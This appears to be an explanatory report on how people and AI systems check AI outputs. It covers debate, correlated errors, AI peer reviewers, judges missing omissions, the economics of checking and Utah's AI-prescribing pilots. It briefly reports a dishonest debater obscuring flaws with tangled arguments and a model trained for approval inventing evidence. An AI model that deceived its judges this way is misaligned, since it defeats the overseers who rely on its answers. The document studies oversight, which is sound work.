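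When both sides of a debate become more skilful, advantages such as fluency and a confident tone should roughly cancel out. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) explains that the honest side may still gain, because in many fields it is easier to point out a flaw in a false claim than to defend the claim against every objection. With more skill, an honest debater will find the flaw more often, but a dishonest one still has no real flaw to find. Debate therefore works only if truth gives an advantage that persists or grows as the debaters improve, since otherwise the judge would hear two equally convincing cases.

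This may explain the contrast with Wen and colleagues' experiment, where a model trained for approval had no opponent to expose its invented evidence. Khan and colleagues' test also suited debate well because the questions were about stories that the judges could not read in full but the debaters could quote. The quotations gave the judges some direct evidence, which is often unavailable in other disputes.

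Later studies with human judges have found smaller benefits:

| | Change with debate | Change with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Up 6.9% | Down 1.3% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 41.3% to 57.6% correct | 51.3% to 48.8% correct |

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 on people with mainstream or sceptical views, and debate helped even though many of these judges already had strong opinions. The gain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) looks larger, but the judges who saw debates started about ten points behind those with a single adviser, so some of their improvement may only have closed that gap. That paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy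 rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise could easily be chance in a study this small (p = 1.0).

Results for AI judges conflict. One 2026 paper found that weaker models did not correct their judgements through debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion for a narrower task, in which a weak model sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument, then decides whether to reward the answer during training. It also summarises a 2025 study of four oversight games. At a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, debate gave the overseer the highest success rate, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

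*FindTheFlaws* gives reasons to expect debate to work less well on harder problems. A model may reach the right answer by recognising a pattern it cannot put into words. If a different answer is easier to defend, debate rewards the model for choosing that one. A dishonest debater may also make an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater cannot find the flaw (the *obfuscated arguments* problem). Judges who understand less of the subject also have more reason to rely on how fluent an argument is or on what they already believe.

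Rare errors also make it harder for an oversight method to improve on simply trusting the model. In many debate experiments, the single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it is a poor strategy. But in ordinary use, a model gives the answer it considers best, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model that chose its own answer.

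Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a judge picks the right side in 90% of debates. The judge catches 18 errors but overturns 98 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. If the judge's verdict is final, debate does more harm than good. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also did more harm than good when they overruled the better AI. Debate could still help decide what to look up. The judge would doubt 116 answers, and checking only those against their sources would find 18 of the 20 errors without overturning any correct answers.

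## Can AI systems do the checking?

An AI reviewer is cheap and does not get bored, although the one in Lijo's experiment stopped looking figures up when it expected few errors. In two tests from 2026, researchers planted errors in scientific papers, and the best AI reviewers found between 71% and 81% of them. How much an AI reviewer adds to existing checks depends on whether it catches errors that the other checkers miss.

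### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers examine the same outputs, and an error gets through only if both miss it. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the share of errors that both miss is

m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if the checkers are independent, meaning that one missing an error doesn't change the chance that the other misses it too, and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. The first term is what independent checkers would miss, and the second is the extra amount due to *correlated errors*, the tendency of two checkers to go wrong on the same items.

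If each checker misses 20 of every 100 errors, the formula gives:

| Correlation of misses | Errors that both miss | Errors that the second checker adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.41 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 14 | 6 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

The two middle correlations in the table come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which found 0.41 between the errors of people and those of a model, and 0.60 between the errors of two models. The study measured mistakes in answering questions, not in reviewing someone else's answers, so the table only illustrates what correlations of that size would mean for checking.

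Overlap in what the checkers miss matters most when the checkers are good. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors independently, both would miss one error in 10,000. If their misses had a correlation of 0.41, both would miss about 42 in 10,000. In that case, a firm that multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate its undetected errors by a factor of about 40.

### Where people and models differ

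Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception in transcripts and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Somebody who always knew which of them to believe would have been right on 78.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of items, but both were wrong on 22%. People therefore share many of the model's errors, though fewer than a second model does.

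Nobody has found a reliable way to tell whether to believe the person or the AI. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports a similar problem on an earlier set of tasks, where people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, but combining their answers gained only 0.4 points. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did not show where people could help.

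These tasks were also unusually favourable to human checkers, because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. A model that is right 98% of the time leaves people far fewer errors to correct.

### AI help can make people repeat the AI's errors

One way to help human checkers is to give them an AI assistant. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers for which its confidence was high.

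| | Raters' accuracy on all items | Raters' accuracy on items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. These figures imply that the correlation between the raters' errors and the model's rose from about 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.7. So a person helped by Sonnet shared about as many of Sonnet's errors as Gemini did, and adding that person was statistically much like adding a second model.

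Showing people alternatives did not help them reject a wrong answer. On a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time. Help also made people worse at recognising dangerous plans. They judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly without help, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

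The comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues recruited each group in a separate study, and their records do not show random assignment, so the groups may have differed in ability. But if the raters with help were simply weaker, they should have done worse on all items. Instead, they did 7 to 12 points better on the items the model got right, as one would expect if they were following the model.

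Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a kind of help that avoided this problem. Their raters judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, after an AI fact-checker had searched the web for evidence on each one. The researchers focused on 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about and varied how much of its work the raters saw.

Raters without help were right 71.3% of the time when the AI fact-checker was right and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations scored 79.3% and 64.0%, though the increase from 61.5% to 64.0% could easily be chance. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Seeing the AI argue for both verdicts, a simple form of debate, neither helped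 nor misled raters.

Evidence can help even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, because a rater can read the same quotation and reach a different verdict. But once the raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with the verdict and a confidence score, now made them less accurate than having no help.

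Jain and colleagues also show that accuracy can improve when an AI decides which items people should check. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when unaided people judged the 280 cases where it was unsure, and to 91.3% when people with the evidence did. This is one of the few studies to show people and an AI together outperforming an AI that is more accurate than the people are.

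But the percentages imply that the fact-checker made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people checked. Nobody checked the other 125 because the fact-checker was confident about them. They made up about three-quarters of the errors left in the best version of the system. Sending uncertain cases to people uses their time efficiently, but it doesn't catch errors in the cases the AI is confident about.

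### Reviewing scientific papers

Researchers who plant errors in a paper can measure a reviewer's miss rate because they know what there is to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) altered or deleted text in ten psychology papers to create 100 errors, ranging from faulty statistics to unjustified claims about causes. The best reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of them, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

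Running the same model again did not uncover more errors, so the gain came from using different systems. But the gain was far smaller than it would have been if the systems had missed errors independently. In that case, all eleven systems in Litvak's ranking would have missed the same error less than once in 6,000 errors, but they all missed the same seven of the 100.

The scores are weak evidence of how often these systems miss ordinary mistakes. The models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so he replaced them with harder ones. He also used a model to determine whether a review had identified each error, and checked only some of the results himself.

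He did not measure false alarms, which could determine whether such a reviewer saves any work. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments may have pointed out real faults in the original papers, but somebody would have to check them. The review cost about 30 cents a paper, but at two minutes a comment, a person would need more than an hour and a half to read and test the comments for each paper.

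In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested for false alarms by having AI systems review clean copies of papers as well as copies with planted errors. The 357 errors were spread across 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Most of the twelve systems had a false-positive rate below 10%. The choice of model affected detection the most. When three leading models were given the same instructions, the best and worst differed by about 50 points.

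Their astrophysics results also show how tools help a reviewer. Claude Code, an agent that can run calculations and fetch papers, used the same Claude model as in the first row. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, uses models from three companies, tests calculations with code and must open the papers an article cites.

| Share of planted errors found | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other | All |
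|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

Skepthical found far more of the false claims about cited papers than any other system, which fits the idea that a checker needs evidence from outside the text. On the machine-learning papers, though, it found 53%, while the best single models found up to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned the machine-learning literature well. If so, opening the source helps most in fields that a model has learned less well. Even then, Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics, so retrieving the right document did not guarantee that it would detect the error.

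Most systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones. If better models make mainly subtle errors, a miss rate averaged over both kinds will therefore understate the share of their errors that these systems miss.

### Same model or a different one?

Many people ask a model to review its own work, perhaps in a new conversation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared this with review by another company's model, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude, with 150 planted errors. Starting a new conversation made no significant difference to how well Claude reviewed its own work.

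Two reviews by Claude, each in a new conversation, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%. Reviews by different models also overlapped less, with both reviews finding 37% to 46% of the errors that at least one found, compared with 52% when Claude did both.

The second model may have helped simply because it was a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the experiment, and a small, cheap outside model did no better than Claude reviewing itself. Song also discarded one set of Claude's reviews because he could not establish that the records were genuine model output, and he could not fully verify the rest. The experiment supports choosing a capable second reviewer, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from using a different model.

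### Errors that leave no trace

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. For example, he removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their advance plan for the study. None of the AI reviewers asked whether the researchers had left out inconvenient results, as a careful reader would.

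*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied this weakness in medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft notes for the patient's record. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual automatic check is to have another model compare the note with a transcript of the consultation.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each a good note and a copy with one error. They measured how often a model acting as judge gave the flawed copy the lower score, where 50% is no better than chance. Across eight judge setups, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% for omissions. Rewording the instructions, taking a vote among several judgements and automatically optimising the prompt did not make the judges usable for finding omissions.

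Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the model can compare a false statement with the transcript but has nothing to examine when a statement is missing. They therefore had the model first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. This replaced the vague question "is anything missing?" with specific ones.

The change helped, but most omissions still went undetected. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the good notes. A more elaborate version, which named the missing fact, flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the good ones. Suppose 100 notes in 10,000 lack an important fact. The first version would find about 37 of them and raise about 614 false alarms, while the second would find about 25 and raise about 267.

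Both versions failed when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. For instance, a finding might be missing from the record of the examination but still appear in the doctor's conclusion, so a check for whether the note mentions it would pass.

People don't seem to share this weakness. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. If that holds more widely, human reviewers would be especially useful for finding omissions, because they would catch some that several AI reviewers would all miss. In the market report, an analyst who knows the industry might notice that a table leaves out a major competitor, while a model could confirm every figure in the table and find nothing wrong.

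### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Models' errors might overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was higher for more accurate models, and for models that shared a developer or a basic design. According to Song's summary, the study covered more than 350 models, and the rate was about 60% on one set of tests. If each question had four options and the models picked among the three wrong ones at random, the rate would be 33%.

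This measure matters when someone compares the answers of two models and investigates any disagreement, because identical wrong answers would look like confirmation. It does not measure how often both models are wrong at once, which is what φ captures. A high rate also does not prove that the models share a hidden flaw. The researchers acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may therefore converge on those.

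*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure of similarity, which excludes the agreement expected simply because both models are accurate. It also found that more capable models were more alike. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend. The paper warns that people may rely more on AI checkers as errors get harder to see, just as those checkers become more likely to make the same errors.

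Both papers predate the leading models of late 2026, so the trend may have changed. If it continued, two models could still miss fewer errors together than before. Suppose two checkers each used to miss 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.4 between their misses, so that about 10.4% got past both. Each now misses 5%, with a correlation of 0.7, so that about 3.6% get past both. The pair misses fewer errors, but because of the higher correlation, the second checker now catches only 28% of what the first one misses, down from 48%, which weakens the case for adding it.

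### Judgements without an answer key

Unlike a planted error, much of the work that organisations might want an AI to check has no known correction, such as deciding which of two research plans is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 such decisions about AI safety research, using proposals written by a Claude model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept only comparisons in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

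Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 comparisons, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from chance. Fable 5 matched the preferences more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal answered it.

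These scores measure agreement with experts, and the experts could be wrong. Before the discussions and filtering, the experts agreed with each other only an estimated 53% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so a model that disagreed with the experts might sometimes have been right. Still, these results offer little support for replacing an organisation's experts with AI reviewers.

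## How much checking is worth its cost, and when can it stop?

Lijo's rule for how long a well-informed checker should look comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

### The value of another minute

Suppose an AI draft contains an error with probability p. An error takes κ (kappa) minutes to find on average and R minutes to repair, while missing it loses c minutes later. Koopman assumed that someone who searches steadily, with no clue where to look, has the same chance of success in each further minute. On that assumption, if there is an error, the chance that it is still undetected after t minutes is e^(−t/κ), which is 37% after κ minutes and 14% after 2κ minutes.

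The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is

t + p × [R × (1 − e^(−t/κ)) + c × e^(−t/κ)]

The first term is the time spent checking, and the second is the cost of repairing an error or of missing it. At the start, a checker finds errors at a rate of p/κ per minute, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if p(c − R)/κ is greater than 1, which means that the error rate must be above a threshold:

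p₀ = κ/(c − R)

Above the threshold, the best time to stop is after

t = κ ln(p/p₀)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so the threshold is 0.85%. The total expected time per draft, including repairs and missed errors, falls from 18.3 minutes at a 10% error rate to 9.5 minutes at 2% and 3.0 minutes at 0.5%.

### Harder errors and higher stakes

If errors become more persuasive, as they did in some of the training experiments, they take longer to find and κ rises. This table shows how long a well-informed checker would spend on each draft:

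| Error rate | Original example | Errors take twice as long to find | Missed errors cost ten times as much | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 17.7 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 40.9 minutes |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 15.9 minutes | 24.8 minutes |
| 0.5% | None | None | 9.0 minutes | 11.0 minutes |
| Threshold | 0.85% | 1.7% | 0.08% | 0.17% |

Doubling the search time doubles the threshold. At an error rate of 10%, the checker should look for longer, because they still have a good chance of finding an error. At 2%, the checker should spend less time than before, because they now find half as many errors per minute. Checking for the remaining 1.7 minutes saves only about nine seconds per draft compared with not checking. In this example, the doubling justifies a longer check only when the error rate is above 3.4%. More persuasive errors are therefore a reason to check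 for longer only while errors are fairly common or the stakes are high.

Rarer and more persuasive errors are always a reason to look for a quicker way of checking. If citations to the exact page of each source cut the average search from 5 minutes to 2.5, then at an error rate of 2% the checker would spend 3.9 minutes instead of 4.3, and the share of drafts with undetected errors would fall from 0.85% to 0.42%.

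A system can also produce more undetected errors and still be the better choice. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the average search for an error lengthens from 5 minutes to 10. Undetected errors double, from 0.85% to 1.7% of drafts, but the total expected time spent on checking and errors falls from 18.3 minutes per draft to 11.9. Even if the new errors were impossible to find, the total would be only 12 minutes, since 2% of drafts would each lose 600 minutes.

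When stakes are high, checking remains worthwhile at much lower error rates. If a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile until errors fall to about one in 1,200 drafts. Above that rate, each tenfold fall in errors saves the same 11.5 minutes of checking, so improving accuracy from 90% to 99% saves as much as improving it from 99% to 99.9%.

Full review also limits how much time AI can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. Lijo calculates that if people spend that long reviewing every output, even a perfect and instant model could make the work only 3.7 times faster. *The Checking Problem* therefore advises firms to ask suppliers whether the system can detect its own errors and whether its citations can be traced, since both affect how long review takes.

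### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that checkers consider all the harm a missed error does, but that harm often falls on somebody else. Suppose a missed error loses the organisation 600 minutes and the checker only 60. The checker's own threshold is then 5/50, or 10%, so a self-interested checker would not review drafts even from a system that is wrong one time in ten. The organisation would lose an average of 60 minutes per draft, instead of 18.3 with checking. Some apparent complacency may be a sensible response to such incentives.

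The formula also assumes that anyone who searches long enough will find the error, but rereading may never reveal some errors. If rereading can reveal only half of a system's errors, a well-informed checker would still miss errors in 5.9% of drafts when the error rate is 10%, and in 1.8% when it is 2%. In that case a more accurate system does reduce undetected errors, because it makes fewer of the errors that rereading can't reveal.

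Other searches have a definite end. Lijo's AI reviewer, for example, had nine figures to check in each brief. It caught 32% of the planted errors when it looked up one figure, 48% when it looked up three, and all of them when it looked up all nine. A complete check of a short list can therefore do better than 0.85%, which is the best rate worth aiming for under the formula.

When Lijo replaced Koopman's assumption with other patterns of search, the logarithmic rule no longer held, and undetected errors rose or fell with the system's error rate. But over-trust did harm in 11 of his 12 comparisons and helped in none.

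The model also allows for only one important error per draft and assumes repairs work. A real report may contain several errors with a common cause, so finding one is a reason to look harder for others. The formula minimises average cost, so it does not suit work where a few errors are catastrophic.

### The cost of over-trust

If a checker believes that errors are m times rarer than they are, and still does some checking, the extra cost per draft is

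κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Suppose the error rate is 10% and the checker believes it is 1%. The checker spends 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3 and misses errors in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. The work, including repairs, appears to take about 12 minutes less, but the total is 33.5 minutes higher once the missed errors are counted. A manager who measures only how quickly staff finish would reward the checker who underestimates the error rate.

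Trusting a model too little does less harm here than trusting it too much. A checker who believes that errors are ten times more common than they are wastes about 7 minutes per draft. Lijo concludes that if people are going to misjudge a model, they should err on the side of suspicion.

That advice fails once a system is good enough. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the best policy is not to check, so someone who believes the rate is 0.05% loses nothing. Someone who believes it is 5% will check each draft for 8.9 minutes, a net loss of 6.4 minutes compared with not checking. So as errors become rarer, overestimating the error rate may become a worse mistake than underestimating it, unless the stakes rise too.

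Lijo's experiment shows how an AI reviewer behaves when it is told the wrong error rate. Lijo gave the reviewer 40 briefs and told it that 3% contained a wrong figure, when 30% did. The figures came from company filings that appeared after the models' training data, so the reviewer had to look them up. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, which made a full check worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%.

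The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs. Over-trust saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure, which raised the average time lost to missed errors from zero to 135 minutes. Skipping the check was reasonable given the reviewer's instructions, and the fault lay in the 3% figure they contained. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

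Few people know c as exactly as this reviewer did. Lijo suggests instead calculating how large the loss from an error would have to be to cancel the time saved. He applies this to a trial in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly. Those who had an introduction to prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Using GPT-4 this way was worthwhile only if a wrong answer could be corrected in less than about 47 minutes.

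### False alarms

Lijo's formula leaves out false alarms, which matter more as errors become rarer. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly objects to 5% of correct outputs. For every 1,000 outputs, the results are:

| Error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
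| 0.1% | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% |

The checker is equally skilled in every row. Its objections become less reliable because there are fewer errors to catch and slightly more chances to object to a correct output.

How much this matters depends on how the firm handles objections. If it accepts every objection, this checker improves accuracy only when the error rate is above 5.9%.

The checker can stay useful for longer if somebody looks up the evidence first. If that takes 15 minutes per objection, the firm needs about 19 minutes per error found when the error rate is 20%, 108 minutes at 1%, and 950 minutes at 0.1%. In Lijo's example, finding an error saves 590 minutes, so following up objections is worthwhile at 1% but not at 0.1%.

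When errors are rare, reducing false alarms does more good than increasing detection. At an error rate of 1%, only 17% of a checker's objections would be right even if it caught every error. Halving its false alarms instead of improving detection would raise that share to 24%. When six out of seven objections are wrong, staff may also get used to dismissing them and dismiss the correct one too.

### Choosing which outputs to check

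A firm can vary how it checks each output. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) considers a cheap check that estimates the probability that an output is right, and an expensive one that determines whether it is. Under the best policy, the firm sets two thresholds for that probability. It accepts outputs above the higher threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and runs the expensive check on those in between.

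Suppose the thorough check takes a firm 15 minutes, accepting a wrong output loses 600 minutes, and rejecting a right one wastes 90 minutes because somebody has to redo it. The firm should accept an output if it is at least 97.5% likely to be right (1 − 15/600), reject it if that likelihood is below 16.7% (15/90), and otherwise check it. As a system improves, more of its outputs reach the upper threshold, so the firm checks fewer of them.

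This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and the AI fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study was confident about more than half of the sentences it got wrong.

Agreement among several models can mislead in the same way. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI workers that vote on an answer and a verifier that can check only some of the votes. The best policy starts with the checks that most reduce the chance of error. In one version, each worker has a 20% chance of being wrong in most cases, but in one case in ten something misleads all of them and each has a 90% chance of being wrong.

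Which votes to check first depends on whether the verifier is independent of the workers. By the paper's formulas, unanimous votes are wrong 24% of the time, 5–4 votes 21%, and 7–2 votes only 6%. Unanimous votes are wrong so often because independent workers seldom all agree and misled ones often do. If the verifier is wrong only 2% of the time in every case, it should check the unanimous votes first. If whatever misleads the workers always misleads the verifier too, checking a unanimous vote makes the result slightly worse, so the verifier should check the close votes instead.

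### Showing that errors are rare

Each of these calculations depends on the error rate, which a firm has to estimate for its own tasks. It can do so by auditing, which means checking a random sample of outputs thoroughly enough to find any error.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n audited outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So after n audits with no errors, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

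| To show that the error rate is below | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.85% | 352 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In Lijo's example, a firm needs 352 clean audits before it can justify stopping its checks. If a missed error costs ten times as much, the firm needs about 3,600, because errors must be rarer before it can stop, and showing that they are takes more audits.

A good system can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.2%, less than a quarter of the threshold, there is only a 49% chance that 352 audits will find no errors. After one error, the firm would need about 560 audits in total, with no further errors, to support the same claim.

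The audits must also catch more errors than ordinary checks do. If the auditors miss 30% of errors, 352 clean results show only that the error rate is below 1.2%. People also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect). Audits of similar outputs provide less evidence, because their successes may share a cause.

A full check took 27 minutes in Lijo's experiment, so an audit of 352 drafts would take 158 hours. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a firm that then stops giving each draft a 4.3-minute check saves about 2.6 minutes per draft, after allowing for the extra errors it misses. It would need to process roughly 3,700 drafts to make up the time spent on the audit. A firm with a few hundred drafts a year would probably do better to keep checking each one briefly, or to use evidence from others who use the same system for the same task.

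When the stakes are lower, an audit can justify stopping checks much sooner. The AI that drafted Lijo's briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them, which puts its error rate below 2.1%, under the experiment's 4.5% threshold. In a comparison on 20 sets of filings, using that AI with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having a stronger model write the briefs alone. Neither method let an error through, so the review added time and expense without preventing any more errors.

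### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is reducing checks in stages in a medical pilot that began in October 2026. An AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. These limits make errors less harmful and cases more alike, so the argument for reducing checks is stronger here than in most of medicine.

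Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. Physicians then review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes this review as weekly, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), quoting the company, describes a 10% sample each month.

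If the first 100 reviews found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%. With 500 reviews and no errors, the limit would be 0.6%. The pilot, however, allows some disagreement. According to ABC News, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and obtain written approval from the state. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the agreement target, but the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%.

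The safety target is stricter, but 500 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. If one patient in 1,000 suffered a serious adverse event, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams but would be harder to accept for drugs that can kill.

Sampling will detect a common problem fairly soon but will miss most individual errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong. A 10% sample would include one of the ten wrong prescriptions on average, and none in more than a third of months. Physicians will also review every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a doctor, which should catch some of the rest. A wrong treatment that prompts no complaint could still go unnoticed.

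Utah has tried to make Nolla Health bear the cost of its AI's errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm that its AI causes. This should give the company a stronger reason to check the AI's outputs than it would have if patients bore the loss.

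An older pilot shows why reviews of real cases matter. In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. A state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). Deseret News (2026) reported a similar figure from the company.

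Agreement was lower once the pilot began. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. In the other cases, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the file. At least one of the two supported the renewal in 97% of cases.

Many of the first physicians' objections were therefore debatable, and the 9% is not an error rate. Still, anyone who set the level of checking by the earlier figure would have expected less than 1% disagreement and found at least three times that much. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the state has started its own review.

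The severity of errors matters as well as their frequency. The state reported on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that, after about three months, it had received no reports of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had classed its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The state said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions, and the pilot was still in its first stage, in which a practitioner authorised every request.

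### When the evidence stops applying

A clean audit is evidence about only one version of a system. If the supplier changes the model, the old results become weaker evidence, and nobody can tell how much weaker without checking the new version. If a firm audits ten drafts a week and its supplier replaces the model every three months, the firm will have about 130 audits of each version, enough to show an error rate below 2.3% but not below 0.85%.

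The people who run a pilot can also change the system in response to its results. Physicians judged 31% of the Doctronic AI's clinical referrals to a doctor overly cautious, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce false alarms, but the newly approved renewals would be ones the AI used to refer to a doctor, so the 91% agreement on its earlier approvals would be weak evidence about them.

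Utah's application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, asks companies how they will return to an earlier stage if performance worsens. This works only if someone keeps auditing after routine checks stop and reviews more cases whenever the model changes.

When a system's error rate varies across tasks, the average can hide a group of cases where the system does poorly, such as the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam. Suppose 95% of a firm's drafts are routine, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 5% are unusual, with an error rate of 10%. The average is 0.6%, below the 0.85% threshold, so the firm might stop checking altogether and let through about six errors per 1,000 drafts.

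Spending 12.3 minutes on each of the 50 unusual drafts would let through only 1.4 errors. The checks would take about ten hours and save nearly 35 hours after subtracting the time spent on them. Under Koopman's theory, the same rule applies to any search. The searcher looks only where the target is likely enough to be, and searches each of those places until the remaining chance of a miss is the same in all of them.

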